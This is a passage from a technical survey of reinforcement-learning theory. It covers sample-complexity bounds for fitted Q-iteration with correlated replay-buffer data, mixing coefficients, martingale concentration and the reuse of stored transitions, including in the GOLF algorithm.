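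An agent that is still collecting data can also correct overestimates by trying the overestimated action and adding the worse-than-predicted outcome to its buffer. This correction isn't possible when the data set is fixed.

Chi and colleagues present a pessimistic algorithm for problems with $S$ states, a separate value for every pair, and known rewards between 0 and 1. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of i.i.d. transitions that suffices is of the order of

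$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this by 1,000, compared with one million in the bound for fitted Q-iteration. In this setting, at least, most of the factor of one million is avoidable. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from counts, and its sample size grows with the number of states, so the result does not carry over directly to neural networks.

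Chen, Chi and colleagues report in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) that sharp results of this kind exist only for relatively basic settings. The book concentrates on finite state and action sets without function approximation. In that setting, algorithms that first estimate the transition probabilities are statistically optimal, while several standard variants of Q-learning need more data than necessary in some regimes. It is an open question whether an algorithm that never estimates these probabilities can be optimal in every regime while using less memory.

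## Correlation between neighbouring transitions in the buffer

Suppose a single fixed policy collects all the data. If it has run long enough for the distribution of states to settle, the process is stationary and every transition in the buffer follows the same distribution $\mu$. The i.i.d. assumption then fails only because the transitions are not independent.

### Estimating a mean from correlated data

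The simplest thing to estimate from a buffer is an average. Compute a number $z_i$ from each of $n$ consecutive transitions, and suppose that each has variance $\sigma^2$ and that numbers $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho^k$. The variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho^k\Big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

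For $\rho = 0.9$ the last factor is 19, so a million transitions determine the mean about as precisely as an effective sample size of 52,600 independent ones. Replay cannot increase the effective sample size, because it only redraws the same stored values.

The running example below is a chain with two equally likely states that switches with probability 0.05 at every step, so states $k$ steps apart have correlation $0.9^k$.

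*Finite-Time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Experience Replay* (Lim and Lee, 2023) studies how this affects an algorithm that learns while it collects data. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. After every step it moves its estimate for the current state a fraction $\alpha$, the step size, of the way towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With a constant $\alpha$ the estimates never settle completely, because each update adds noise. The version with replay keeps the latest $N$ transitions in a buffer and averages its updates over $L$ random draws. Lim and Lee prove that larger $N$ and $L$ reduce the error caused by the constant step size.

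The variance of a single update depends on both the minibatch size $L$ and the buffer size $N$. For fixed values and correlation $0.9^k$, the minibatch average has a variance of about $\sigma^2/L$ from the random draws plus $19\sigma^2/N$ from the buffer. With $L = 32$ and $N = 1{,}000$, these are $0.031\sigma^2$ and $0.019\sigma^2$. With $N = 100{,}000$, the buffer's part drops to $0.0002\sigma^2$. However, the buffer's part matters more than its share of this variance because it largely persists from one update to the next.

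Lim and Lee's proof covers a separate value for every state and a fixed policy, and they expect the argument to extend to Q-learning.

### Mixing and blocking

A correlation describes one pair of numbers, but a regression bound has to hold for every function in a class. Theorists therefore measure dependence between whole stretches of data. Let $Z_t$ be the state-action pair at time $t$. The $\beta$-mixing coefficient at distance $k$ is

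$$\beta(k) = \sup_t\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{A}\big|P(A\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t)-P(A)\big|\Big],$$

where $A$ ranges over all events that depend only on what happens from time $t+k$ onwards. It measures how much knowing the past can change the probability of a later event, averaged over possible pasts. A process is exponentially $\beta$-mixing if $\beta(k) \le Ce^{-ck}$ for some positive constants $C$ and $c$. The two-state chain has $\beta(k) = 0.9^k/2$, which is below 0.005 after 44 steps.

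The $\tau$-mixing coefficient compares averages of functions instead of probabilities of events:

$$\tau(k) = \sup_t\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{h}\big|\mathbb{E}[h(Z_{t+k})\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_t]-\mathbb{E}[h(Z_{t+k})]\big|\Big],$$

where $h$ ranges over functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. The inner quantity is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.

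A process can be $\tau$-mixing without being $\beta$-mixing. One example is a number between 0 and 1 that is halved at every step and then increased by either 0 or 1/2 at random. In binary, each step adds a random digit at the front and shifts the old digits back one place. After 20 steps, the starting value affects the current value by less than one part in a million, so $\tau(20)$ is below $10^{-6}$. But the starting value's digits are all still there from the 21st place onwards, so they determine it exactly, and $\beta(k)$ is 1 at every distance $k$. Such small differences have little effect on a smooth function, so $\tau$-mixing is the more natural condition for smooth functions. Halgryn and colleagues show that on a bounded state space every exponentially $\beta$-mixing process is also exponentially $\tau$-mixing.

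Some policies produce trajectories that never mix. If the agent alternates forever between two states, then $\beta(k)$ is 1/2 at every distance $k$, even though averages over an even number of steps are exact. Mixing is therefore sufficient but not necessary for learning from a trajectory.

The standard way to use mixing is blocking, which Yu introduced in 1994. Blocking divides the trajectory into blocks of length $a$ and keeps every other block, so the $q$ kept blocks are at least $a$ steps apart. The probability of any event involving the kept blocks then differs by at most $q\,\beta(a)$ from what it would be if the blocks were independent. A proof can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the independent blocks, add $q\,\beta(a)$ to the failure probability, and treat the skipped blocks in the same way.

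For a million steps of the two-state chain, blocks of 117 steps keep $q\,\beta(a)$ below 0.01, and 4,273 blocks are kept. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of each block's average, so it treats the data as about 4,300 independent values, a twelfth of the effective sample size for the mean. For longer trajectories the block length must grow in proportion to $\log n$, so the number of blocks grows as $n/\log n$.

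Some algorithms themselves leave gaps between stretches of data. Reverse experience replay takes $L$ consecutive transitions and makes one update for each, from the last to the first. If $s_1$ leads to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$, the algorithm updates the value at $s_2$ before using it in the label for $s_1$, so a reward at the end of the sequence can affect all earlier states in a single pass. Correlation within a sequence is therefore useful for computation, but according to Lim and Lee, existing proofs for this method keep a gap between sequences so that the sequences are nearly independent.

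Jiang, Li and Xue (2024), in *A Tighter Convergence Proof of Reverse Experience Replay*, note that the earlier convergence rate requires $\eta L \le 1/3$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the number of transitions in a sequence. For $L=32$, $\eta$ can be at most about 0.01. They state a bound without this limit for environments that are linear in known features and claim that it gives faster convergence, but the formula in their theorem does not support this claim. In the earlier analysis, one pass multiplies the error from the starting weights by at most $1-\eta L/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the data cover the features. The new formula replaces $\eta L$ with $2\eta-2\eta^2$ for $L=2$, which is less than the earlier $2\eta$, and with $-6\eta^2$ for $L=3$, which makes the factor larger than 1.

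### Bounds for a single trajectory

Antos, Szepesvári and Munos (2008) analysed fitted policy iteration with data from a single trajectory. Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration*, follow their proof closely. They too assume that the trajectory is stationary and exponentially $\beta$-mixing, and measure the function class by its pseudo-dimension. But they study the average reward per step over an infinite horizon, without a discount factor. Repeated backups may not converge in that setting, so they multiply each fitted function by $k/(k+2)$ in round $k$, which lets them prove a rate of convergence. The functions can still grow from round to round. A second algorithm keeps them bounded by also shifting each function so that its largest and smallest values are equally far from zero.

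| | i.i.d. transitions | Single trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Bellman error of a round | $1/n$ | $1/\sqrt n$ |
| Transitions for a shortfall of $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | $\epsilon^{-12}$ |
| The same, with shifted functions | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-8}$ |

The exponents follow from the bound on the shortfall, which contains a term that falls as $1/K$ with the number of rounds $K$ and another that is $K$ times the largest root-mean-square Bellman error. A shortfall of $\epsilon$ needs about $1/\epsilon$ rounds and a Bellman error of about $\epsilon^2$, or $\epsilon^4$ when squared. Without the shift, the functions grow with $K$, so the squared error is of order $K^2/n$ for i.i.d. data and $K^2/\sqrt n$ for a trajectory. Setting these equal to $\epsilon^4$ with $K \approx 1/\epsilon$ gives sample sizes of order $\epsilon^{-6}$ and $\epsilon^{-12}$. The shift removes the factor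 $K^2$, which reduces them to $\epsilon^{-4}$ and $\epsilon^{-8}$.

Halving the shortfall takes 64 times as many transitions for i.i.d. data and 4,096 times as many for a trajectory. This gap arises because Lee and Ryu use Bernstein's inequality for i.i.d. data and Hoeffding's for the trajectory, not because of correlation. Hoeffding's inequality gives the slow rate $1/\sqrt n$ even for independent data. For a fixed function class, mixing adds only logarithmic factors in $n$ and a constant that depends on how fast the process mixes.

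### Neural networks under τ-mixing

Halgryn and colleagues extend the theorem of Fan and colleagues on deep networks to dependent data. They first ask whether sampled transitions inherit mixing from the trajectory. If a sampler picks distinct transitions and lists them in the order they occurred, two transitions $k$ places apart in the sample were at least $k$ steps apart in the trajectory, so the sample's $\tau$-mixing coefficients are no larger than the trajectory's. This holds for uniform sampling without replacement if the algorithm sorts the sample by time afterwards, and for a sampler that takes contiguous blocks with gaps between them.

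DQN samples with replacement, so the same transition can appear twice. The distance between the copies is then zero, which breaks the proof. This has little effect on a single minibatch, because with a buffer of a million transitions only about one minibatch of 32 in 2,000 contains a repeat, and the average loss doesn't depend on the order of the sample. But repeats are common over a whole round of 320,000 draws. The theorem concerns the regression over such a round, so $n$ below is the number of distinct transitions in it.

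Let $s$ be the smoothness and $d$ the dimension of the hardest part of the backup, the one with the largest ratio $d/s$. Halgryn and colleagues prove that after $K$ rounds the average gap between $Q^*$ and the Q-function of the final policy is at most

$$\frac{C\,\phi\,\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{\log^3 n}{n}\right)^{\frac{s}{2s+2d}}+\frac{4\gamma^{K+1}R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\phi$ is a concentrability coefficient, $|A|$ the number of actions and $C$ a constant. The corresponding exponent for i.i.d. data is $s/(2s+d)$. For $s=2$ and $d=10$, the exponent falls from 1/7 to 1/12, so halving the error takes $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as many transitions instead of 128 times. Without constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 would take ten million i.i.d. transitions and a trillion correlated ones.

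### Where the slower exponent comes from

Halgryn and colleagues attribute the loss to overlapping information in nearby samples, which reduces the effective sample size. But the effective sample size in their proof is of order $n/\log n$. Substituting this into the i.i.d. rate would leave the exponent at 1/7 and add only a logarithmic factor, about $13.8^{1/7} \approx 1.5$ for a million transitions.

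The exponent changes because of the inequality they use for dependent data. For independent data, the probability that an average misses its mean by $u$ standard deviations of a single value falls roughly as $e^{-nu^2/2}$ for small $u$. Their inequality gives a probability that falls as $e^{-cu\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}}$, where $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the effective sample size and $c$ a constant. This is much weaker when $u$ is large compared with $1/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$, and a union bound over many functions needs exactly that range. If $N$ is the covering number of the class, the deviation that covers all functions is of the order of $\ln N/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. Since the standard deviation of a loss difference is proportional to the root-mean-square error $\sqrt e$, the bound on the squared error $e$ becomes

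$$e \lesssim \sqrt e\cdot\frac{\ln N}{\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e \lesssim \frac{(\ln N)^2}{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}.$$

The i.i.d. bound grows with $\ln N$, while the bound for correlated data grows with $(\ln N)^2$. With $\ln N = 100$ and 10,000 effective samples, the i.i.d. formula gives 0.01 and the formula for correlated data gives 1.

Since $\ln N$ is roughly proportional to the effective number of parameters $p$, the term balanced against the approximation error is now $p^2/n$ instead of the earlier $p/n$. The best network size becomes $p = n^{d/(2s+2d)}$, which gives the exponent $s/(2s+2d)$.

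Independent data satisfy the mixing condition because their mixing coefficients are all zero, so the theorem applies to them and gives the exponent 1/12. Fan and colleagues prove 1/7 for the same kind of data. Correlation alone therefore can't explain the slower rate, and Halgryn and colleagues have no lower bound showing that correlated data require it.

Their analysis also assumes that the label noise is independent of the state and action, which is rarely true of Bellman labels. If the next state and reward are deterministic given the state and action, the label has no noise, while in the earlier example with states A and B the noise was $+0.18$ or $-0.72$. The main cancellation in their proof requires only that the noise have mean zero given the state and action, so a version without independence may be possible. However, they take the bound on the noise term from earlier work on regression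 with $\tau$-mixing data, and anyone extending the result would have to check every step of that bound's proof.

In a trajectory, the noise in a label also depends on later inputs. The next state-action pair contains the next state, so it shows whether the environment moved to A or to B, which reveals the noise in the previous label. An argument that treats all inputs as fixed and only the noise as random therefore fails, but one that moves forward in time and conditions only on the past still works.

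### Measurements in three environments

Halgryn and colleagues also measured dependence in three environments from Gymnasium, a standard collection of test problems: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), FrozenLake (crossing a small grid of slippery ice) and LunarLander (landing a spacecraft). They trained a DQN agent in each environment, using two hidden layers of 256 units, then recorded 500 runs of its final greedy policy.

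Halgryn and colleagues approximate $\tau(k)$ with a score computed from sequences of state-action pairs. For each pair in a sequence, they find the 20 most similar pairs and record what followed each of them $k$ steps later. They then compute the Wasserstein distance between these 20 outcomes and the outcomes for the whole sequence. The score is the largest distance in the sequence minus the same quantity for a randomly shuffled version, to remove the part due to small samples. They describe the score as a proxy for $\tau(k)$ because it conditions on a single earlier state-action pair instead of the whole past and is estimated from a finite sample.

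In all three environments, the dependence between transitions was clearly above zero at short distances and declined with distance. The decline was fast and roughly exponential in FrozenLake and LunarLander but much slower in CartPole, where exponential mixing is doubtful. Within minibatches of 128 transitions, the dependence score fell roughly exponentially in all three, including CartPole.

The trajectory result is good evidence against independence, because the method would not create dependence beyond the noise that the shuffling removes. The minibatch result is weaker evidence for the paper's mixing assumption, because the minibatches came from a block sampler rather than DQN's uniform sampling. By the paper's notation, the blocks had 42 transitions with gaps of 2, so a minibatch covered only 134 consecutive steps. One sentence in the appendix reverses the two numbers, which would spread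 a minibatch over 2,774 steps and could explain the faster decay in CartPole. Uniform sampling from CartPole's buffer of 100,000 would leave an average of about 780 steps between neighbours.

The method also lowers the score at long distances. At distance 80, a minibatch of 128 has only 48 pairs left, so 20 neighbours make up 42% of the data and can't differ much from the whole. At distance 107, the neighbours include all the remaining pairs and the score is zero, a cutoff that Halgryn and colleagues identify as an artefact. They ran each experiment once, with a single choice of settings, because one environment took several days of computing.

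### When correlation only delays the i.i.d. rate

The effective sample size of 52,600 applies to estimating a mean, and regression can do much better. Suppose the function class contains only constants and the correct backup has the same value in both states of the two-state chain. The fitted constant is the average label, so its error is the average noise. Each noise term has mean zero given everything before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and the variance of the fit is $\sigma_\xi^2/n$, where $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the variance of the label noise. This variance is the same as for i.i.d. data, however rarely the chain switches.

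Now suppose the backup is higher by $b$ in one state and lower by $b$ in the other, so no constant can match it, and the noise comes only from random rewards. The fit's variance becomes $(\sigma_\xi^2+19b^2)/n$, compared with $(\sigma_\xi^2+b^2)/n$ for i.i.d. data. If $b$ equals $\sigma_\xi$, correlation makes the variance ten times as large, because the approximation error depends on the state and so persists across steps and averages out slowly, while the label noise is new at every step.

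Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, prove a general version of the favourable case. They assume that the class contains the target $g$ and that the noise has mean zero given the past. Correlation could then cause harm in only one way, by making a function that is far from $g$ look close to it on the sample. To rule this out, it is enough that the sample shows at least one eighth of each distant function's true squared distance from $g$. This is easier to guarantee than a sample average close to the true value in both directions. For functions bounded by $B$, their bound in its simplest case is

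$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f-g\|_\mu^2 \le 8M_n + r^2 + B^2N_r\exp\Big(-\frac{n}{8C\,\Gamma^2}\Big).$$

Here $M_n$ measures how well the class can fit the noise, and its upper bound is the same as for i.i.d. inputs. The accuracy $r$ can be chosen small enough that $r^2$ is negligible, and $N_r$ is the number of functions needed to approximate those at distance $r$ from $g$. Dependence enters only through $\Gamma^2$, which is 1 for independent data and about 380 for the two-state chain. Once $n$ is large enough that the exponential term is negligible, the error matches the i.i.d. rate up to a constant.

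The constant $C$ comes from hypercontractivity, which requires the average fourth power of $f-g$ to be at most $C$ times the square of its average second power, for every $f$ in the class. This rules out functions whose errors are concentrated in very rare states. An error confined to states with probability $p$ gives $C = 1/p$, so the rarer the states, the more samples are needed before dependence drops out of the leading term. If the functions are merely bounded, Ziemann and Tu can't remove dependence from that term.

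With $C = 2$ and $\Gamma^2 = 380$, the exponent is $n/6{,}080$. A million transitions are enough for classes in which $\ln N_r$ is below about 150. The network with 68,864 weights considered earlier had a bound of 2.7 million on its log covering number, and for a class of that size the formula would require more than ten billion transitions.

For classes of smooth functions, Ziemann and Tu recover the i.i.d. exponent $s/(2s+d)$ when $s$ is greater than $d/2$. With $s=2$ and $d=3$, this exponent is 2/7, whereas the formula of Halgryn and colleagues gives 1/5. Halving the error therefore takes about 11 times the data instead of 32 times. Ziemann and Tu's result does not cover $s=2$, $d=10$, so it neither confirms nor improves the exponent of 1/12 for correlated data in that case.

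The lower bounds also depend on whether the class contains the target. Ziemann and Tu cite a 2020 result by Nagaraj and colleagues that, in linear regression, the loss of effective sample size is unavoidable in the worst case if no function in the class matches the target. If one does, mixing affects only how many samples the learner needs before it reaches the i.i.d. rate. The multiscale replay of Nakul and colleagues, whose error tracks that of i.i.d. updates for a fixed policy and linear features, also fits the second case.

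In fitted Q-iteration, every round falls in the favourable case if Bellman completeness holds and the target was fixed before the environment generated the data. A network that grows with the data usually only approximates the backup, so part of its error behaves like the $19b^2$ in the example. That part shrinks as the approximation improves, but no result here shows whether it shrinks fast enough for deep networks to reach the i.i.d. exponent on a trajectory.

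## Regression when the policies collecting the data change and old data are reused

Regression theory can still apply when a learning agent's policy changes and its data are dependent, as long as every round uses new transitions. If later rounds reuse stored transitions, the same argument fails, and the usual fix roughly doubles the complexity term in the bound.

### Fresh batches and martingale noise

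Haußmann and colleagues analyse fitted Q-iteration when the agent collects $n$ new transitions in each round $k$, uses them for a single regression and then discards them. The agent's policy may depend on the whole history and may even change within a batch.

The regression equation still holds for new transitions, so the noise $\xi_i = Y_i-(TQ_k)(X_i)$ in the label $Y_i$ has mean zero given the state-action pair $X_i$ and everything before it. These noise terms form a martingale difference sequence. They may depend on each other, for example because an unlucky label leads the agent to noisier states, but Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities both have versions for such sequences.

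The state-action pairs need separate treatment, because their distribution changes. Let $\mu_{k,i}$ be the distribution of $X_i$ given the history before it. Haußmann and colleagues measure the Bellman error under the average of these conditional distributions,

$$\bar\mu_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mu_{k,i}.$$

This average is itself random. In the earlier example with the actions left and right, an agent that acts at random 10% of the time chooses left in either 95% or 5% of its later episodes, depending on the first outcome. These choices are strongly correlated before that outcome is known. Given the outcome, they are independent draws with a known probability, so the correlation is no longer a problem for the regression. The first outcome still affects how tightly the bound limits the error for each action. If left makes up 5% of $\bar\mu_k$, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 allows an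 error of up to about 0.45 in the value of left.

### A bound from sequential complexity

The first bound of Haußmann and colleagues controls $\Delta_k$, the largest gap between any candidate function's loss on the sample and its expected loss under the conditional distributions. The regression picks the candidate with the lowest sample loss. The sample losses of this candidate and of the best function in the class each differ from their expected losses by at most $\Delta_k$, so the squared Bellman error exceeds the squared approximation error by at most $2\Delta_k$.

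Rademacher complexity bounds such a gap for i.i.d. data, with the sample points fixed in advance. The sequential version lets each point depend on the signs drawn before it, just as an agent's next state can depend on earlier noise:

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(\mathcal{G}) = \sup_{z}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\left|\sum_{t=1}^n \sigma_t\, g\big(z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big)\right|\right].$$

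Here $\sigma_t$ are the signs and $z$ is any rule for choosing the next point. The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains the squared losses of all candidates for one fixed target, and the bound uses the worst target. The expected value of $\Delta_k$ is at most $2\mathfrak{R}_n/n$.

Choosing points adaptively can make a simple class much more complex. One example is the class of functions of one number that equal 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. For 10,000 points chosen in advance, the best threshold gives a sum of about 80. If the rule instead chooses each point by bisection, moving down after a plus and up after a minus, some threshold gives 1 at every plus and 0 at every minus, and the sum is about 5,000. The bound is therefore useless for this class, although the class is easy to learn from i.i.d. data.

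For linear functions and kernel classes with values up to $Q_{\max}$, the sequential complexity grows only as $\sqrt n$, and the expected root-mean-square Bellman error is at most the approximation error plus

$$4\,Q_{\max}\,n^{-1/4}.$$

Haußmann and colleagues also derive a version of the bound for neural networks that doesn't depend on the width. It has the same exponent but includes a factor $1+4\sqrt2\,(\ln(en^2))^{3/2}$ for every layer. For a million transitions and three layers, the product of these factors is about 650 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

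No refinement of this method can give a rate faster than $n^{-1/4}$, because if the rule $z$ returns the same point every time, a single function with loss $\ell$ at that point makes $\mathfrak{R}_n$ at least $\ell\sqrt{n/2}$. Like the argument behind the slow rate for i.i.d. data, the method does not use the fact that most of the noise cancels when the regression compares two candidates.

### A faster bound from covering numbers

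The second bound compares the noise of each candidate with the candidate's own distance from the target. Take a finite class that contains $TQ_k$, and write $g = f-TQ_k$ for a candidate $f$. On the sample, the loss of $f$ exceeds the loss of $TQ_k$ by

$$\sum_i g(X_i)^2-2\sum_i\xi_i\,g(X_i).$$

Each term of the second sum has mean zero given the past. With high probability, for all candidates at once, the absolute value of that sum is at most $\frac18\sum_i g(X_i)^2+4Q_{\max}^2\ell$, where $\ell$ is $\ln(6K|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)$ and $K$ is the number of rounds. Noise can therefore lower a candidate's excess loss by at most a quarter of its squared distance from the target, plus a constant. The regression picks a candidate whose excess loss is at most zero, so it satisfies $\sum_i g(X_i)^2\le\frac{32}{3}Q_{\max}^2\ell$.

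A second martingale argument shows that the squared distance under $\bar\mu_k$ is at most 1.5 times the average squared distance on the sample, plus $12\,Q_{\max}^2\ell/n$. Combined with the earlier steps, this bounds the squared Bellman error by $28\,Q_{\max}^2\ell/n$, which is the fast rate.

The general theorem covers infinite classes and allows an approximation error $b_k$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, in every round,

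$$\|Q_{k+1}-TQ_k\|_{\bar\mu_k}\le 3b_k+20\,Q_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(Q_{\max}/n)+\ln(6K/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the covering number in the largest difference over all inputs, and an inexact optimiser adds a further term. For a network with $p$ weights and a fixed architecture, the square root is of order $\sqrt{p\ln n/n}$. The two bounds are easiest to compare for a linear class with ten features, scaled so that its functions can reach $Q_{\max}$. The table gives the number of transitions per round that guarantees a given expected error.

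| Expected error, as a share of $Q_{\max}$ | Sequential complexity | Covering numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26 billion | 3 billion |
| 0.1% | 256 trillion | 360 billion |

This bound also gives no guarantee for the threshold functions. Any two of them differ by 1 somewhere between their thresholds, however close the thresholds are, so no finite set of functions covers the class.

### Why neither bound needs mixing

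When a fixed policy generates a trajectory, mixing ensures that averages along it approach averages under the stationary distribution. Haußmann and colleagues instead compare each sample only with its own conditional distribution, so the differences are martingale terms however slowly the process mixes.

The bound applies only to states that the agent has visited. On an unbroken trajectory, each transition starts in the state where the previous one ended, so the history already determines that state. The distribution $\bar\mu_k$ is therefore concentrated on the visited states. The two-state chain that switches with probability 0.05 stays in one state for a whole batch of ten steps with probability 0.63, and the bound then does not apply to the other state. A mixing assumption would limit how long the chain can avoid a state. Haußmann and colleagues instead require the data collection to cover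 the relevant states, for instance by restarting the agent at random.

Balancing the covering-number bound against the approximation error of smooth functions gives the i.i.d. exponent $s/(2s+d)$ under $\bar\mu_k$, whereas Halgryn and colleagues obtained a slower rate under the stationary distribution. So label noise from an adaptive or correlated process doesn't slow the rate by itself.

### What fails when a stored transition returns

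New transitions make up only 4% of DQN's buffer in each round, so an algorithm that used only those would discard most of its data. But when old transitions are reused, the history already determines their labels, so the conditional distribution of each stored transition given the history is a single point. As Haußmann and colleagues note, the gap $\Delta_k$ between sample loss and conditional loss is then exactly zero. The bound still holds but is uninformative, because $TQ_k$ no longer minimizes the conditional loss.

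An extreme case shows how large the resulting bias can be. Suppose an action gives no reward and leads to one of a million states with equal probability. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the buffer hold 1,000 records of this action. If the target network gives the value 1 to the next states in the buffer and 0 to all others, every label is 0.9, while the true backup is at most 0.0009. A target fixed in advance would almost never match the buffer this way, but a trained target network might, because the next state of one record is the starting state of the record after it, so earlier rounds have fitted the network at exactly those states.

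The problem arises only when the environment is random. If the reward and next state are deterministic, every label equals the backup of the target in use, so stored transitions are as good as new ones for this part of the argument.

### Covering every pair of candidate and target

The repair extends the union bound over pairs, which Chen and Jiang use for i.i.d. data, to data from a changing policy. We again assume that all values lie between 0 and $Q_{\max}$ and that the class is finite and Bellman complete.

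1. Fix a candidate $f$ and a target $g$ in advance. For transition $i$, let $Y_i^g = r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}g(s_i',a')$ and
$$Z_i(f,g)=\big(f(X_i)-Y_i^g\big)^2-\big((Tg)(X_i)-Y_i^g\big)^2.$$
Because $g$ is fixed, the label noise has mean zero given everything before the transition. The conditional mean of $Z_i$ is therefore the expected value of $(f-Tg)^2$ under the distribution $\mu_i$ from which the agent drew $X_i$.
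2. The conditional variance of $Z_i$ is at most $4Q_{\max}^2$ times this mean, by the same factoring as for i.i.d. data.
3. Apply Freedman's inequality, the martingale version of Bernstein's. If no term of a martingale difference sequence exceeds $R$, then for any $\eta$ between 0 and $1/R$ the sum of the terms is at most $\eta$ times the sum of their conditional variances plus $\ln(1/\delta')/\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta'$. Taking $\eta = 1/(8Q_{\max}^2)$ gives
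$$\sum_{i=1}^n\|f-Tg\|_{\mu_i}^2\le 2\sum_{i=1}^n Z_i(f,g)+16\,Q_{\max}^2\ln\frac1{\delta'}.$$
4. Set $\delta'=\delta/|\mathcal{F}|^2$ and take a union bound over all pairs. The inequality now holds for every pair at once, including the pair $(Q_{k+1},Q_k)$ that the algorithm produces, however strongly both functions depend on the buffer.
5. Since $Q_{k+1}$ minimises the loss with labels from $Q_k$, and the class contains $TQ_k$, the sum of the $Z_i$ is at most zero.

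Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|Q_{k+1}-TQ_k\|_{\mu_i}^2\le\frac{16\,Q_{\max}^2\ln(|\mathcal{F}|^2/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left-hand side is the squared Bellman error under the buffer's average distribution. Apart from constants, reusing data has the same effect on the bound as it does with i.i.d. data, at most doubling the logarithm. The number of rounds doesn't appear because the bound holds simultaneously for every target that any round could use.

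For infinite classes, a cover replaces the list of functions. One cover serves both roles, because two functions' maxima over actions differ by at most the largest difference between the functions. Haußmann and colleagues add that the cover must be accurate at all inputs. The label takes a maximum over actions in the next state, and a cover that is accurate only at the sampled points may be inaccurate at the other actions.

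In the extreme example, the bound gives no guarantee, as it should. A class that can mark any 1,000 of the million next states has at least $e^{7{,}900}$ members, so its logarithm is almost eight times the number of records. For the network with 68,864 weights, the earlier upper limit on the log covering number was 2.7 million, which doubles to 5.4 million for pairs. With a million transitions, the bound is about $86\,Q_{\max}^2$, which guarantees nothing. In practice, a target network probably depends only weakly on any single transition. Haußmann and colleagues mention stability of the regression as one way to use this, but they don't pursue it.

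### The same step in the GOLF algorithm

Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021) use this argument in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* for an agent that learns online and keeps all its data. Their algorithm, GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), works with episodes of $H$ steps. Fitted Q-iteration fits the function for step $h$ by minimising the loss on labels computed from the function for step $h+1$. GOLF instead keeps every sequence of functions $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$ whose loss at each step is within a tolerance $\beta$ of the lowest possible loss for the same labels. It then follows the greedy policy of the sequence that predicts the highest return from the starting state, adds the new episode to the data and repeats.

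The label for step $h$ comes from $f_{h+1}$, which the algorithm selects using the very transitions that it labels. Jin and colleagues therefore take a cover of whole sequences, so that each element fixes candidate and target together. For values between 0 and 1, they show that the conditional variance of the excess loss is at most 36 times its conditional mean. Freedman's inequality and a union bound over the cover, the $H$ steps and the $K$ episodes complete the step. With $\beta$ of the order of the logarithm of the covering number, every sequence that the algorithm selects satisfies

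$$\sum_{i<k}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^i}\Big[\big(f^k_h-Tf^k_{h+1}\big)^2\Big]\le O(\beta),$$

where $\pi^i$ is the policy of episode $i$. They prove a second version for the state-action pairs that the agent actually visited. The proofs differ only in whether the history includes the current state-action pair. The first version relies on episodes, because a new episode's state at step $h$ is still random given all earlier episodes, whereas on one unbroken trajectory it is already known.

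Liu and colleagues had to assume independent samples to bound the error under this kind of average. The martingale argument does not require that assumption, and it also allows the fit at every step to use the same episodes.

Small errors on past policies guarantee a good next policy only if the environment satisfies a further condition. When such a condition holds with dimension $d$, GOLF finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after about $H^2d\ln N/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $N$ is the covering number. An algorithm can therefore reuse all its old data and keep the usual $1/\epsilon^2$ dependence. Jin and colleagues point out that choosing the most promising sequence is computationally infeasible in general, so GOLF is better evidence about how much data is needed than about practical algorithms. *Eluder dimension* (2026) extends GOLF's confidence sets from squared loss to other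 losses.

### Reuse in other analyses

Lee and Ryu also use the union bound over pairs for i.i.d. data, with Bernstein's inequality and two covers. Haußmann and colleagues analyze the reuse of a single i.i.d. data set in all rounds, and bound the largest gap between sample loss and expected loss over all pairs. This global method gives an error bound that falls only as $n^{-1/4}$ for typical classes, whereas the argument above gives $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms for classes with small covering numbers.

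They state that their analysis does not cover general replay, and they list sample splitting, stability and more refined noise bounds as possible remedies. Their fresh-batch result handles adaptive data, their single-data-set result handles dependent targets, and the step in GOLF, which their list omits, combines the two.

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, face the same problem in a more general setting, where the objective is a concave function of how often the policy visits each state and action. Their algorithm collects a batch of trajectories and then estimates values backwards from the last step. The estimate for step $h+1$ depends on the whole batch, including the next states used in the regression for step $h$, so a bound for a fixed target does not apply. They therefore use a covering argument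 over all value functions that the procedure can produce.

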